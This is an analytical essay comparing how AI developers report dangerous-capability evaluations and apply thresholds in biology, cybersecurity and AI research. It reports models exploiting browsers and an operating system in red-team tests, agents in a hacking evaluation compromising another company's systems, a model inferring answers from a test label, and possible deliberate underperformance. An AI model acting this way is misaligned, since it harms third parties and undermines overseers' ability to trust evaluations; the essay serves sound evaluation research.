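Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but insufficient, and also relies on exercises with people. In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. Every team had help from an expert in using language models. The teams with specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought the task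 would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic does not mention a team that worked without the model, so the evidence that the model made the difference comes mainly from the participants' opinions. Opinions can also differ widely in such small groups. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. These results depend on the people, the scenario and the graders, so OpenAI could hardly reproduce them with another model.

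Anthropic ran similar exercises with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they could not have finished in time without the model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, but he wanted Anthropic to explain "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without that number, readers can see that scores are rising but cannot tell how far they are from the threshold.

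### The Virology Capabilities Test, line by line

The research organisations SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the VCT. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on it, and Astra scored 55.78% or 63.11%, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals.

| Item | Mythos 5.1 | Astra | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Not stated | 322 | Probably |
| Rule for credit | Not stated | Every true statement and no false one | Probably |
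| Model version | Helpful-only or final | Version that refuses | Unclear |
| Refusals | Not stated | Scores given both ways | Unclear |
| Reasoning effort | Adjustable, level not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Number of runs | More than one | Not stated | Unclear |
| Expert average | 22.1% | 22.1% | Yes |
| Indicative score | 22.1% | 31% | No |

The companies report the same expert average, which suggests that they used the same questions and the same rule for giving credit. No whole number of correct answers out of 322 gives OpenAI's score of 55.78%, so if OpenAI used all the questions, it must have averaged several runs. Five is the smallest number of runs that could produce both of its percentages. Developers should state these details in their reports.

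Which model scores higher depends on how refusals are counted. If Anthropic's score came from a helpful-only model that refused almost nothing, the fairest comparison is with Astra's 60.2% on the questions it answered, which puts Astra two points ahead. Astra's other two scores put it two points behind or five points ahead. Chance could explain any of these gaps, because with 322 questions, the usual formula for sampling error requires a difference of about 7.6 points between two independent scores near 58% to make chance unlikely.

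Anthropic also found that its own software could change which of two models ranked higher. It updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings.

| Model | Old implementation | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

Anthropic does not think these changes reflect meaningful differences in ability, which seems reasonable for shifts of three or four points. A gap of that size between Anthropic's score and OpenAI's could just as easily come from differences in their software as from a difference in ability.

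Both models scored far higher than the experts' average, and no plausible correction for settings would reverse that. The scores can therefore be used to compare each model with the experts, but not to rank the two models. The companies' indicative scores also differ because OpenAI used its estimate of the 80th percentile of experts, while Anthropic used the experts' average, so a model that scored 25% would have passed Anthropic's indicative score but not OpenAI's.

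### Two AAV tests with the same name

Anthropic and OpenAI both report an "AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction" test from Dyno Therapeutics, but the tasks differ. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 1,000 sequences with small insertions and asked how likely each was to form a working viral shell. The model had no internet access and no labelled examples from the test. In one condition it had to rely on its own reasoning, and in others it could use or train a protein language model, which learns patterns from many known proteins. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 labelled sequences and asked it to predict how well another 1,100 would assemble. Astra could also search the web.

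Anthropic and OpenAI also score the answers on different scales. Anthropic uses AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. OpenAI uses Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order of all the sequences matches the real one, and guessing gives about zero. Astra's score of 0.528 is a moderate result as a Spearman correlation, but it would be barely better than chance as an AUROC.

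The indicative scores differ just as much. Anthropic's model passes if its reasoning alone beats a simple application of ESM-2, an open-weight protein language model. On OpenAI's version, ESM-2 scores 0.288 and the indicative score is 0.600. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark, while Astra fell short of OpenAI's but also beat ESM-2 comfortably. Because the companies set different standards, these outcomes don't show that Anthropic's model is better at biological design.

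### Cybersecurity

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. Anthropic gives no human comparison for any of the tests, and no score that would place a model in the higher of its two cyber risk tiers. A model reaches that tier when it can conduct whole operations on its own and develop new methods of attack.

| Test and subset | Task and scoring | Scaffold and tools | Attempts | Budget |
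|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Build an exploit; 16 flags mark progress | Standard scaffold from the benchmark's authors | 5 per flaw in each of two modes | 300 turns |
| OSS-Fuzz, about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects | Find and exploit an unknown flaw; five grades | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Firefox 147, 50 types of crash | Turn a known crash into an exploit; none, half or full credit | Container with Firefox's JavaScript engine | 5 per type | Not stated |
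| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | Turn a known flaw into an exploit; pass or fail | Container with source code; scaffold not stated | Not stated | 2 or 6 hours |

OpenAI ran two of the same benchmarks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, but does not give the test settings.

The 100% is only one of several ExploitBench results that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1. The model built a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In ordinary runs it captured an average of 11.80 flags, or 74% if all 16 were available for every flaw. When the scaffold prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61, or 79%. A further measure uses three randomly chosen trials per flaw. Anthropic's wording suggests that a flag counts if any of the three captured it, which would make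 the measure similar to pass@3, but it could also mean an average.

Astra's 100% might refer to any of these measures, or to the share of flaws it exploited at least once. On that last measure, a model that succeeded in only half its runs could still score close to 100% with five attempts per flaw. Android Central's figure is therefore good evidence that Astra is very capable, but it doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that its scores may not be comparable with public leaderboard entries, because it switched safeguards off and used the standard scaffold.

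OpenAI's and Anthropic's ExploitGym results are also hard to compare. OpenAI reports a score of 42.4%, but no whole number of successes out of 869 rounds to that figure, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or tested a subset, unless it rounded down. Testers can also run the benchmark with the target software's usual defences on or off, which could change the score considerably. Anthropic reports the number of successful exploits at two time limits, so a reader would need to know which limit is closer to OpenAI's before converting the counts into percentages.

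A time limit also favours a model that generates text quickly. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Mythos 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast. If generating text took up nearly all of a two-hour run, the model could produce as much in fast mode as it normally would in five hours. A token limit would avoid this difference, but evaluators would still have to decide how to count text that the model reads repeatedly.

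On ExploitGym, a model sometimes breaks in through a different flaw from the one in the task, and the benchmark doesn't count this as a success. An attacker could use any flaw that works, so the score may understate the danger. Anthropic also had each model judge whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so one model could score higher than another partly because it judged more leniently.

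Anthropic's other two tests can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but they measure different parts of the model's ability. On Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage from a successful exploit. On OSS-Fuzz, where the model had to find a flaw itself, Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on only 17 targets. A company that published only the Firefox result would give the impression that its model's attacks succeed almost every time.

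Anthropic has retired CyberGym, another public benchmark, because its models had reached the top of the scale. Retiring a benchmark is reasonable for a company that wants to measure its newest model, but it makes progress harder to follow over time and developers harder to compare if they retire the benchmark at different points.

### Automated AI research

Public benchmarks play a smaller part in Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's older research tasks, so it did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on experience within the company, an internal test called CoBench, a combined index of benchmark results, and an assessment by METR.

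| Evidence | What it measures | Set-up | Attempts and budget | Human comparison | Indicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBench | Finding the cause of past engineering problems | Old copies of Anthropic's code, logs and messages; another model grades the answers | Token budget, size not stated; attempts not stated | Causes that engineers found | At least 85% for a full replacement |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | General ability across many benchmarks | Statistical model combines the scores | Varies by benchmark | None | None; Anthropic looks at the trend |
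| METR's three tests | Open-ended research, speeding up model training, conceptual argument | Access to the model and its reasoning | 10 business days of access; attempts not stated | Expert level, basis not stated | None |
| Internal measures of research speed | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress | Redacted in part | Not applicable | Not applicable | Sustained doubling of the pace |

Anthropic uses CoBench to help rule out that a model could fully replace its research staff. It thinks a model that could do so would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. A lower score is therefore evidence against full replacement, but a higher one wouldn't prove it. A low score is weaker evidence if the test doesn't draw out the model's full ability, and Anthropic noticed that this may have happened with Mythos 5.1. The model scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more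 useful for this kind of work, possibly because it ran shorter investigations with the same token budget. Anthropic doubts that this affected the score much but doesn't report a run with a larger budget.

The scores also can't be compared with those in Anthropic's August Risk Report, because the company had since added some test problems. No one outside Anthropic, including OpenAI, could run CoBench, since it contains Anthropic's own code and internal messages. Outsiders are likely to be unable to run other realistic tests of a company's research for the same reason.

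Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the capabilities index, with a 95% range of 158.20 to 169.00. Mythos 5 scored 159.46 and Opus 5 scored 160.73, so the three are too close to rank with confidence. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, which slightly changes earlier scores. Anthropic based its index on Epoch AI's but warns readers not to compare the two, because its own includes internal results.

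METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In its own small set of tests, METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where progress is easy to measure. It found the model below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks similar to the training-speed test. The summary in Anthropic's card contains no scores from METR's tests.

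### Other developers and their labels

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares disclosures across a wider group of developers. For a Google DeepMind cyber benchmark, it lists eight challenges covering four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and avoiding detection. The published methods it lists also include the test environment and elicitation, such as whether the model could run commands and Python code. Under the same heading of methodological details, the entry for another developer lists only threat modelling and how it constructed its challenges. Of the two, only Google DeepMind's entry helps a reader judge whether the model had a fair chance to succeed.

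Google DeepMind publishes separate reports on how its models relate to its safety framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind calls each of its capability thresholds a Critical Capability Level, but OpenAI uses Critical for the higher of its two levels, so two models described as having reached a "critical" level may have very different abilities.

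Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) uses "high risk" to describe the model before mitigations. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI's High level describes a model's ability and does not change when the company adds safeguards. The two companies' final ratings are not directly comparable, because only Meta's accounts for safeguards.

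### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, or A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, appeared in August 2025. It is meant to help developers write clearer reports and outsiders judge them. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests and lists six subjects for developers to report on.

- Threat relevance: what ability the test measures and how that ability could contribute to harm, with an example question.
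- Test construction: the number and type of questions, and how the developer checked and graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and other conditions.
- Model performance: the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Baselines: the performance of people or other comparison groups, and how the tester measured it.
- Interpretation: how the results led to the conclusion, and what results would have changed it.

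An October 2025 study applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that all three developers reported elicitation conditions poorly.

The September 2026 cards are good in places but still uneven on elicitation. Anthropic's account of the Dyno tests covers attempts, tokens, time, hardware and model version, but its account of the VCT omits nearly all of these. OpenAI usually gives the number of questions and experts, and its two scores show the effect of refusals. But it says only in general terms that it tried various prompts and scaffolds "where relevant", without specifying which of them produced a particular score. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether Astra could search the web during the VCT.

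OpenAI also reports the better of two results in its table for SHP2, a test in which models predict how mutations affect a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, both below the indicative score of 0.60. Reporting the higher score is cautious, and OpenAI discloses that it did so. In the RNA and AAV tests, Anthropic compares its models' average scores with its indicative scores, so the two companies' rules could produce different results even on the same test.

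Neither company makes it easy to see whether it fixed its indicative scores before testing. OpenAI calls the indicative scores for its new biology tests preliminary and expects to revise them. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but doesn't say whether it chose them before seeing Astra's results. Anthropic's card is clearer about the RNA test. The company had found newer measures that separated recent models better, but it still applied its benchmarks to the original measures, to stay consistent with its earlier cards and with how people had been assessed.

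Both companies also correct their cards after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. In its June card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 performed best on a business simulation, from maximum to high. Neither test was a dangerous-capability evaluation, but similar errors could affect those evaluations too. Outsiders have little chance of spotting such errors if a card does not give the test settings.

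### Reasons for leaving details out

Developers have good reason to keep test questions secret, because if the answers appear online, later models may learn them in training and score well without having the ability being tested. Anthropic and Dyno therefore use unpublished sequences, and OpenAI has kept its tacit knowledge questions private.

The need to keep test questions secret doesn't explain why reports omit test settings. The Dyno tests use secret data, yet Anthropic describes their set-up more fully than that of any other biology test in its card. Publishing the number of attempts or the token limit would not help a model answer a question. STREAM does call for an example question, but one VCT question is only about 0.3% of the test, and the developer could choose a harmless one or retire it afterwards.

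Secrecy can also hide faults in a test. OpenAI has retired a protein-binding test in which the model had to find real binders among five candidates. There was always exactly one, which the model was not supposed to know. While reading transcripts, OpenAI discovered that some early versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a correct answer meant naming the one real binder and nothing else, choosing one candidate at random would have scored 20%. The low scores may therefore reflect more about how many candidates the models named than about what they knew about proteins.

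Security is a stronger reason to withhold some elicitation details. A prompt or scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking could help an attacker who has access to the same model. The risk is greater for open-weight models, because their developers cannot block the technique later. But a developer can disclose that it used fine-tuning, web search or 50 million tokens without publishing the prompt or the code. Most of the gaps in the tables concern this general information.

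Anthropic may skip large studies with human participants for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. These choices save work on testing and analysis, but they don't justify leaving out the reasoning effort or number of runs for a completed test, since the company had to choose both to run it. Repeating a test under several settings adds cost, but automated tests are much cheaper to repeat than exercises with experts.

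The case for confidentiality is strongest for measures of a company's own research, which could reveal its plans and progress to competitors. Anthropic redacted many of its leading indicators of research speed for this or similar reasons, describing them only as sensitive. Readers also lose the most when these measures are redacted. One of Anthropic's tests for this threshold is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. Because this outside estimate is so close to a doubling, readers would need the redacted figures to judge whether Anthropic has reached it.

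## How test results become a threshold decision

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's biology skills shows how a developer gets from a test score to a threshold decision. OpenAI began with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and what currently stops them. It considered a novice trying to make a known pathogen and judged that the main obstacle was practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting. The matching threshold, High, requires that a model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021.

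No test measures that directly, so OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work and set an indicative score for each based on expert performance. Astra passed three of the four when refusals counted as correct, and two when they counted as wrong. OpenAI gives no rule for how many a model must pass. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High, and noted that laboratory studies with people might later change that conclusion.

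OpenAI also sets out who decides. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or outside tests. It relies on "holistic judgment" as well as the scores. It then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process.

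At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that assessments will often be partly subjective. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

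### Rule-out tests and saturation

OpenAI's four biology tests are most useful as rule-out tests. A rule-out test is so much easier than causing the harm that a developer can treat a model's failure as evidence that it is below the threshold. Explaining why a cell culture died is easier than guiding a novice through a whole weapons project, so a model that can't explain the dead culture presumably can't guide the novice. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model could do so, because the project has many other obstacles.

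Some invented figures show how much a developer can learn from such a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 90% of the time, and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

With poor elicitation, a dangerous model might pass the test only 60% of the time. A model that failed would then have a 10% chance of being dangerous, nearly four times the chance with better elicitation.

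As models improve, harmless ones begin to pass as well. If 70% of them pass, and dangerous models still pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance of danger only from 20% to about 24%. The developer no longer has a failing score as evidence of safety, and the pass is only weak evidence of danger. Developers call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI suspects that two of the three biology tests Astra passed are saturated or close to it. It has also retired two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models had saturated them.

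### The wording of the thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, in force since July 2026), OpenAI's (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's (version 3.1, April 2026). OpenAI still applied its 2025 wording to Astra in September 2026.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention. | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower, "tracked" level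 covers significant but not severe harm. |
| Cybersecurity | No threshold in the policy's table | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
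| AI research | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | AI use has substantially accelerated AI progress. A higher level covers full automation of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost. |

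None of these thresholds includes a specific test or passing score. Several of the AI research thresholds include numbers, but those numbers concern costs and the pace of progress. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments.

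General wording is practical because models quickly saturate tests. If OpenAI had defined High cyber ability as a score on CVE-Bench, a test it has since retired, it would now have to use a saturated test or rewrite the policy. However, general wording also lets a company choose its tests after seeing how a model performs. OpenAI limits this freedom by promising to set the indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, but it called the indicative scores for Astra's new biology tests preliminary.

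The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new biological weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic would therefore subtract any help that a 2023 model could already provide, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not. As a result, the companies could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

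Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds also depend on expected harm, which varies with the model's ability, the number of potential attackers and the quality of society's defences. A model could cross a threshold because defences had weakened, even if its test scores had not changed.

The thresholds for AI research differ most numerically. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which more computing and better methods together increase effective scale ninefold. At double that pace, which is Anthropic's threshold, effective scale would grow 9² = 81 times in a year. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace. From the same starting rate, that pace sustained for a full year would increase effective scale 9⁵, or about 59,000, times. A company whose progress had tripled in speed would cross Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's Critical level.

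Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies only after AI has already sped up progress, so the company can't use it as an early warning. Anthropic's threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet observed.

Anthropic has found its own AI research threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

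### What the frameworks promise about elicitation

OpenAI makes the most detailed promise. In testing, it tries to match the attacker in its threat model, and it plans to fine-tune the model if it will release the weights. It follows improvements in technique and retests models when needed. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI says it should overcome this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

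With Astra, OpenAI did not fully keep its promise to test a version that almost never refuses. The version it tested for the High level refused more than a quarter of the questions on tacit knowledge. OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, which was cautious but didn't show how well Astra could answer those questions.

OpenAI accepts that any one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, so a score below the indicative level can't by itself show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty but doesn't say how much it adds to a score. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI reported that Astra fell short on all four current tests and concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It used lower bounds to support a claim about the most the model could do.

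Google DeepMind says it will try to test its models with appropriate computing power and scaffolding. It warns that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect others to put much more effort into drawing out those abilities than Google does. For AI research, it may also rely on evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

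Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share its findings, but the main text of its policy sets no standard for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' capabilities as a result, and it began tracking such gaps.

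None of the three companies commits to a number of attempts or a token budget. In the 40-task example, whether the model crossed a 50% threshold depended only on the number of attempts. A developer could therefore get either result by changing that number, without breaking any of the companies' commitments.

### Safety margins

A safety buffer also has to allow for improvement between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels, aiming to place it low enough that a model will trigger it before reaching the critical level, even if the model improves until the next assessment. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses AI companies' documents, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, like Gemini 3 Pro before it.

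When a model triggers an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If it finds the model still far away and the risk acceptable, it may simply change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too low, but the margin between the alert and the critical level then depends on the same judgement that the alert was meant to support.

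Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to set a margin in advance. In 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish its original sixfold buffer, because it could not predict abilities that far ahead with confidence using its methods, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

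Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, kept the longer interval. Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last one, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. How much can change in six months depends on the pace of progress. If abilities double every d months, then after t months they have grown by a factor of

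2^(t/d)

METR estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. In six months, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 at the earlier rate and about 3.2 at the later one.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its time horizon reaches 40 hours, and tests every six months. It would need to set the alert at about 22 hours at the earlier rate, but about 13 hours at the later rate. A model measured at 15 hours would not trigger the 22-hour alert, but by the next test the time horizon could be 48 hours. To keep the alert at 22 hours, the developer would have to test about every three months.

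The alert also has to allow for the elicitation gap. If the true time horizon is 1.5 times the measured one, the alert in this example has to be set at about 8 hours:

40/(3.2 × 1.5) ≈ 8.3

These figures describe progress across successive models. A single model may improve much less in six months, and a developer that tests every new model before release will detect many of the larger jumps. The calculation matters most for models that are still in training or used only inside the company, which can improve a lot between public releases.

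Anthropic no longer uses a fixed multiple of effective compute as a trigger. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This allows a faster response than a six-month schedule, but the company has to notice the change and judge it significant.

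### Four decisions made without proof

Developers have sometimes strengthened safeguards before they knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed its biology threshold, but it could not rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

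Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included stronger security for the weights and filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, multiplied scores in the trial by about 1.7. Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold and released it without the extra protections.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as High. When it released o3 earlier that year, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of this level. That model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI thought the fourth was nearing saturation. In June,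 OpenAI announced that it was preparing stronger safeguards and security controls as its models approached the threshold.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with trained refusals, automatic monitoring of conversations about biology, and enforcement against users who tried to misuse it. It still hadn't settled whether its models had reached the High threshold 14 months later, when it again described a High classification, this time for Astra, as a precaution. Once a company has safeguards ready, it has less reason to pay for studies of whether it needs them.

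In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive proof. The model's success on hacking exercises and known software flaws did not show that it could attack a well-defended organisation, but OpenAI could no longer rule this out. It added safeguards against misuse and a programme that gives verified security professionals wider access. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for this level, and has since strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch.

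The decision about Astra in August 2026 placed a much greater burden on OpenAI. On 6 August, the company concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a "significant number" of tasks were still on hold until they met new security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

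Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But OpenAI had another reason besides the threshold. Before the finding about Astra, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of it. It held back its largest training run for longer, until 28 August. Astra's test results and the incident both supported stronger controls, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done because of the test results alone.

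OpenAI's framework also requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI allowed some work on Astra to continue under its new controls. This met the commitment only if those controls were adequate, and OpenAI had not set out the standard for adequacy in the framework.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

The benchmark scores were weaker evidence than they seemed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where OpenAI combined five attempts per flaw and gave full credit if any attempt took control of the program. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.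 On this version, Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra ran in Codex at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. A test that stopped after a few hours could have missed both results.

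Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on computing budgets, got less clear results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which may partly explain why its results differed from OpenAI's.

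The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts had shown successful attacks on two. The company still had to judge whether Astra could do the same to others. It concluded that the model was Critical and released it on 3 September with limits on advanced cyber work. The two attacks are much stronger evidence than a benchmark percentage, because Astra did a large part of what the threshold describes.

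### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared Anthropic's and METR's results on RE-Bench, also argued in 2025 that developers often reported strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 below its High capability threshold when the model matched or beat experts on several biology tests. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human results or state what result would have changed its conclusion.

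He found similar problems in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Deep Research model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access, but OpenAI did not say what score would indicate danger. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed two of the three, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous ability in Opus 4 without clearly explaining why.

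Weak elicitation made these claims harder to trust. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman also noted that when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it called one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic omitted this warning and said only that the models scored below the benchmark's threshold.

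The companies may still have been right about their models. Answering questions better than an expert is much easier than helping someone build a weapon, and most tests in 2025 did not require a model to keep track of a long project, so a model can score high and still be safe. But a company that relies on this argument needs to say which abilities the model lacks and how it tested for them. A company that dismisses a strong score because the test is too easy also can't use a weak score on another easy test as its main evidence unless it shows that it tried hard to get the model to score higher.

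OpenAI's report on Astra answers part of the criticism by giving an indicative score for each current biology test and explaining which obstacle the test represents. Stein-Perlman had also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much in practice, and Astra is a significant counterexample. The case is weaker evidence that companies will act on less dramatic results, because Astra had demonstrated attacks on real systems and the Hugging Face incident had already exposed failures in OpenAI's controls.

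### Where precaution leaves scores important

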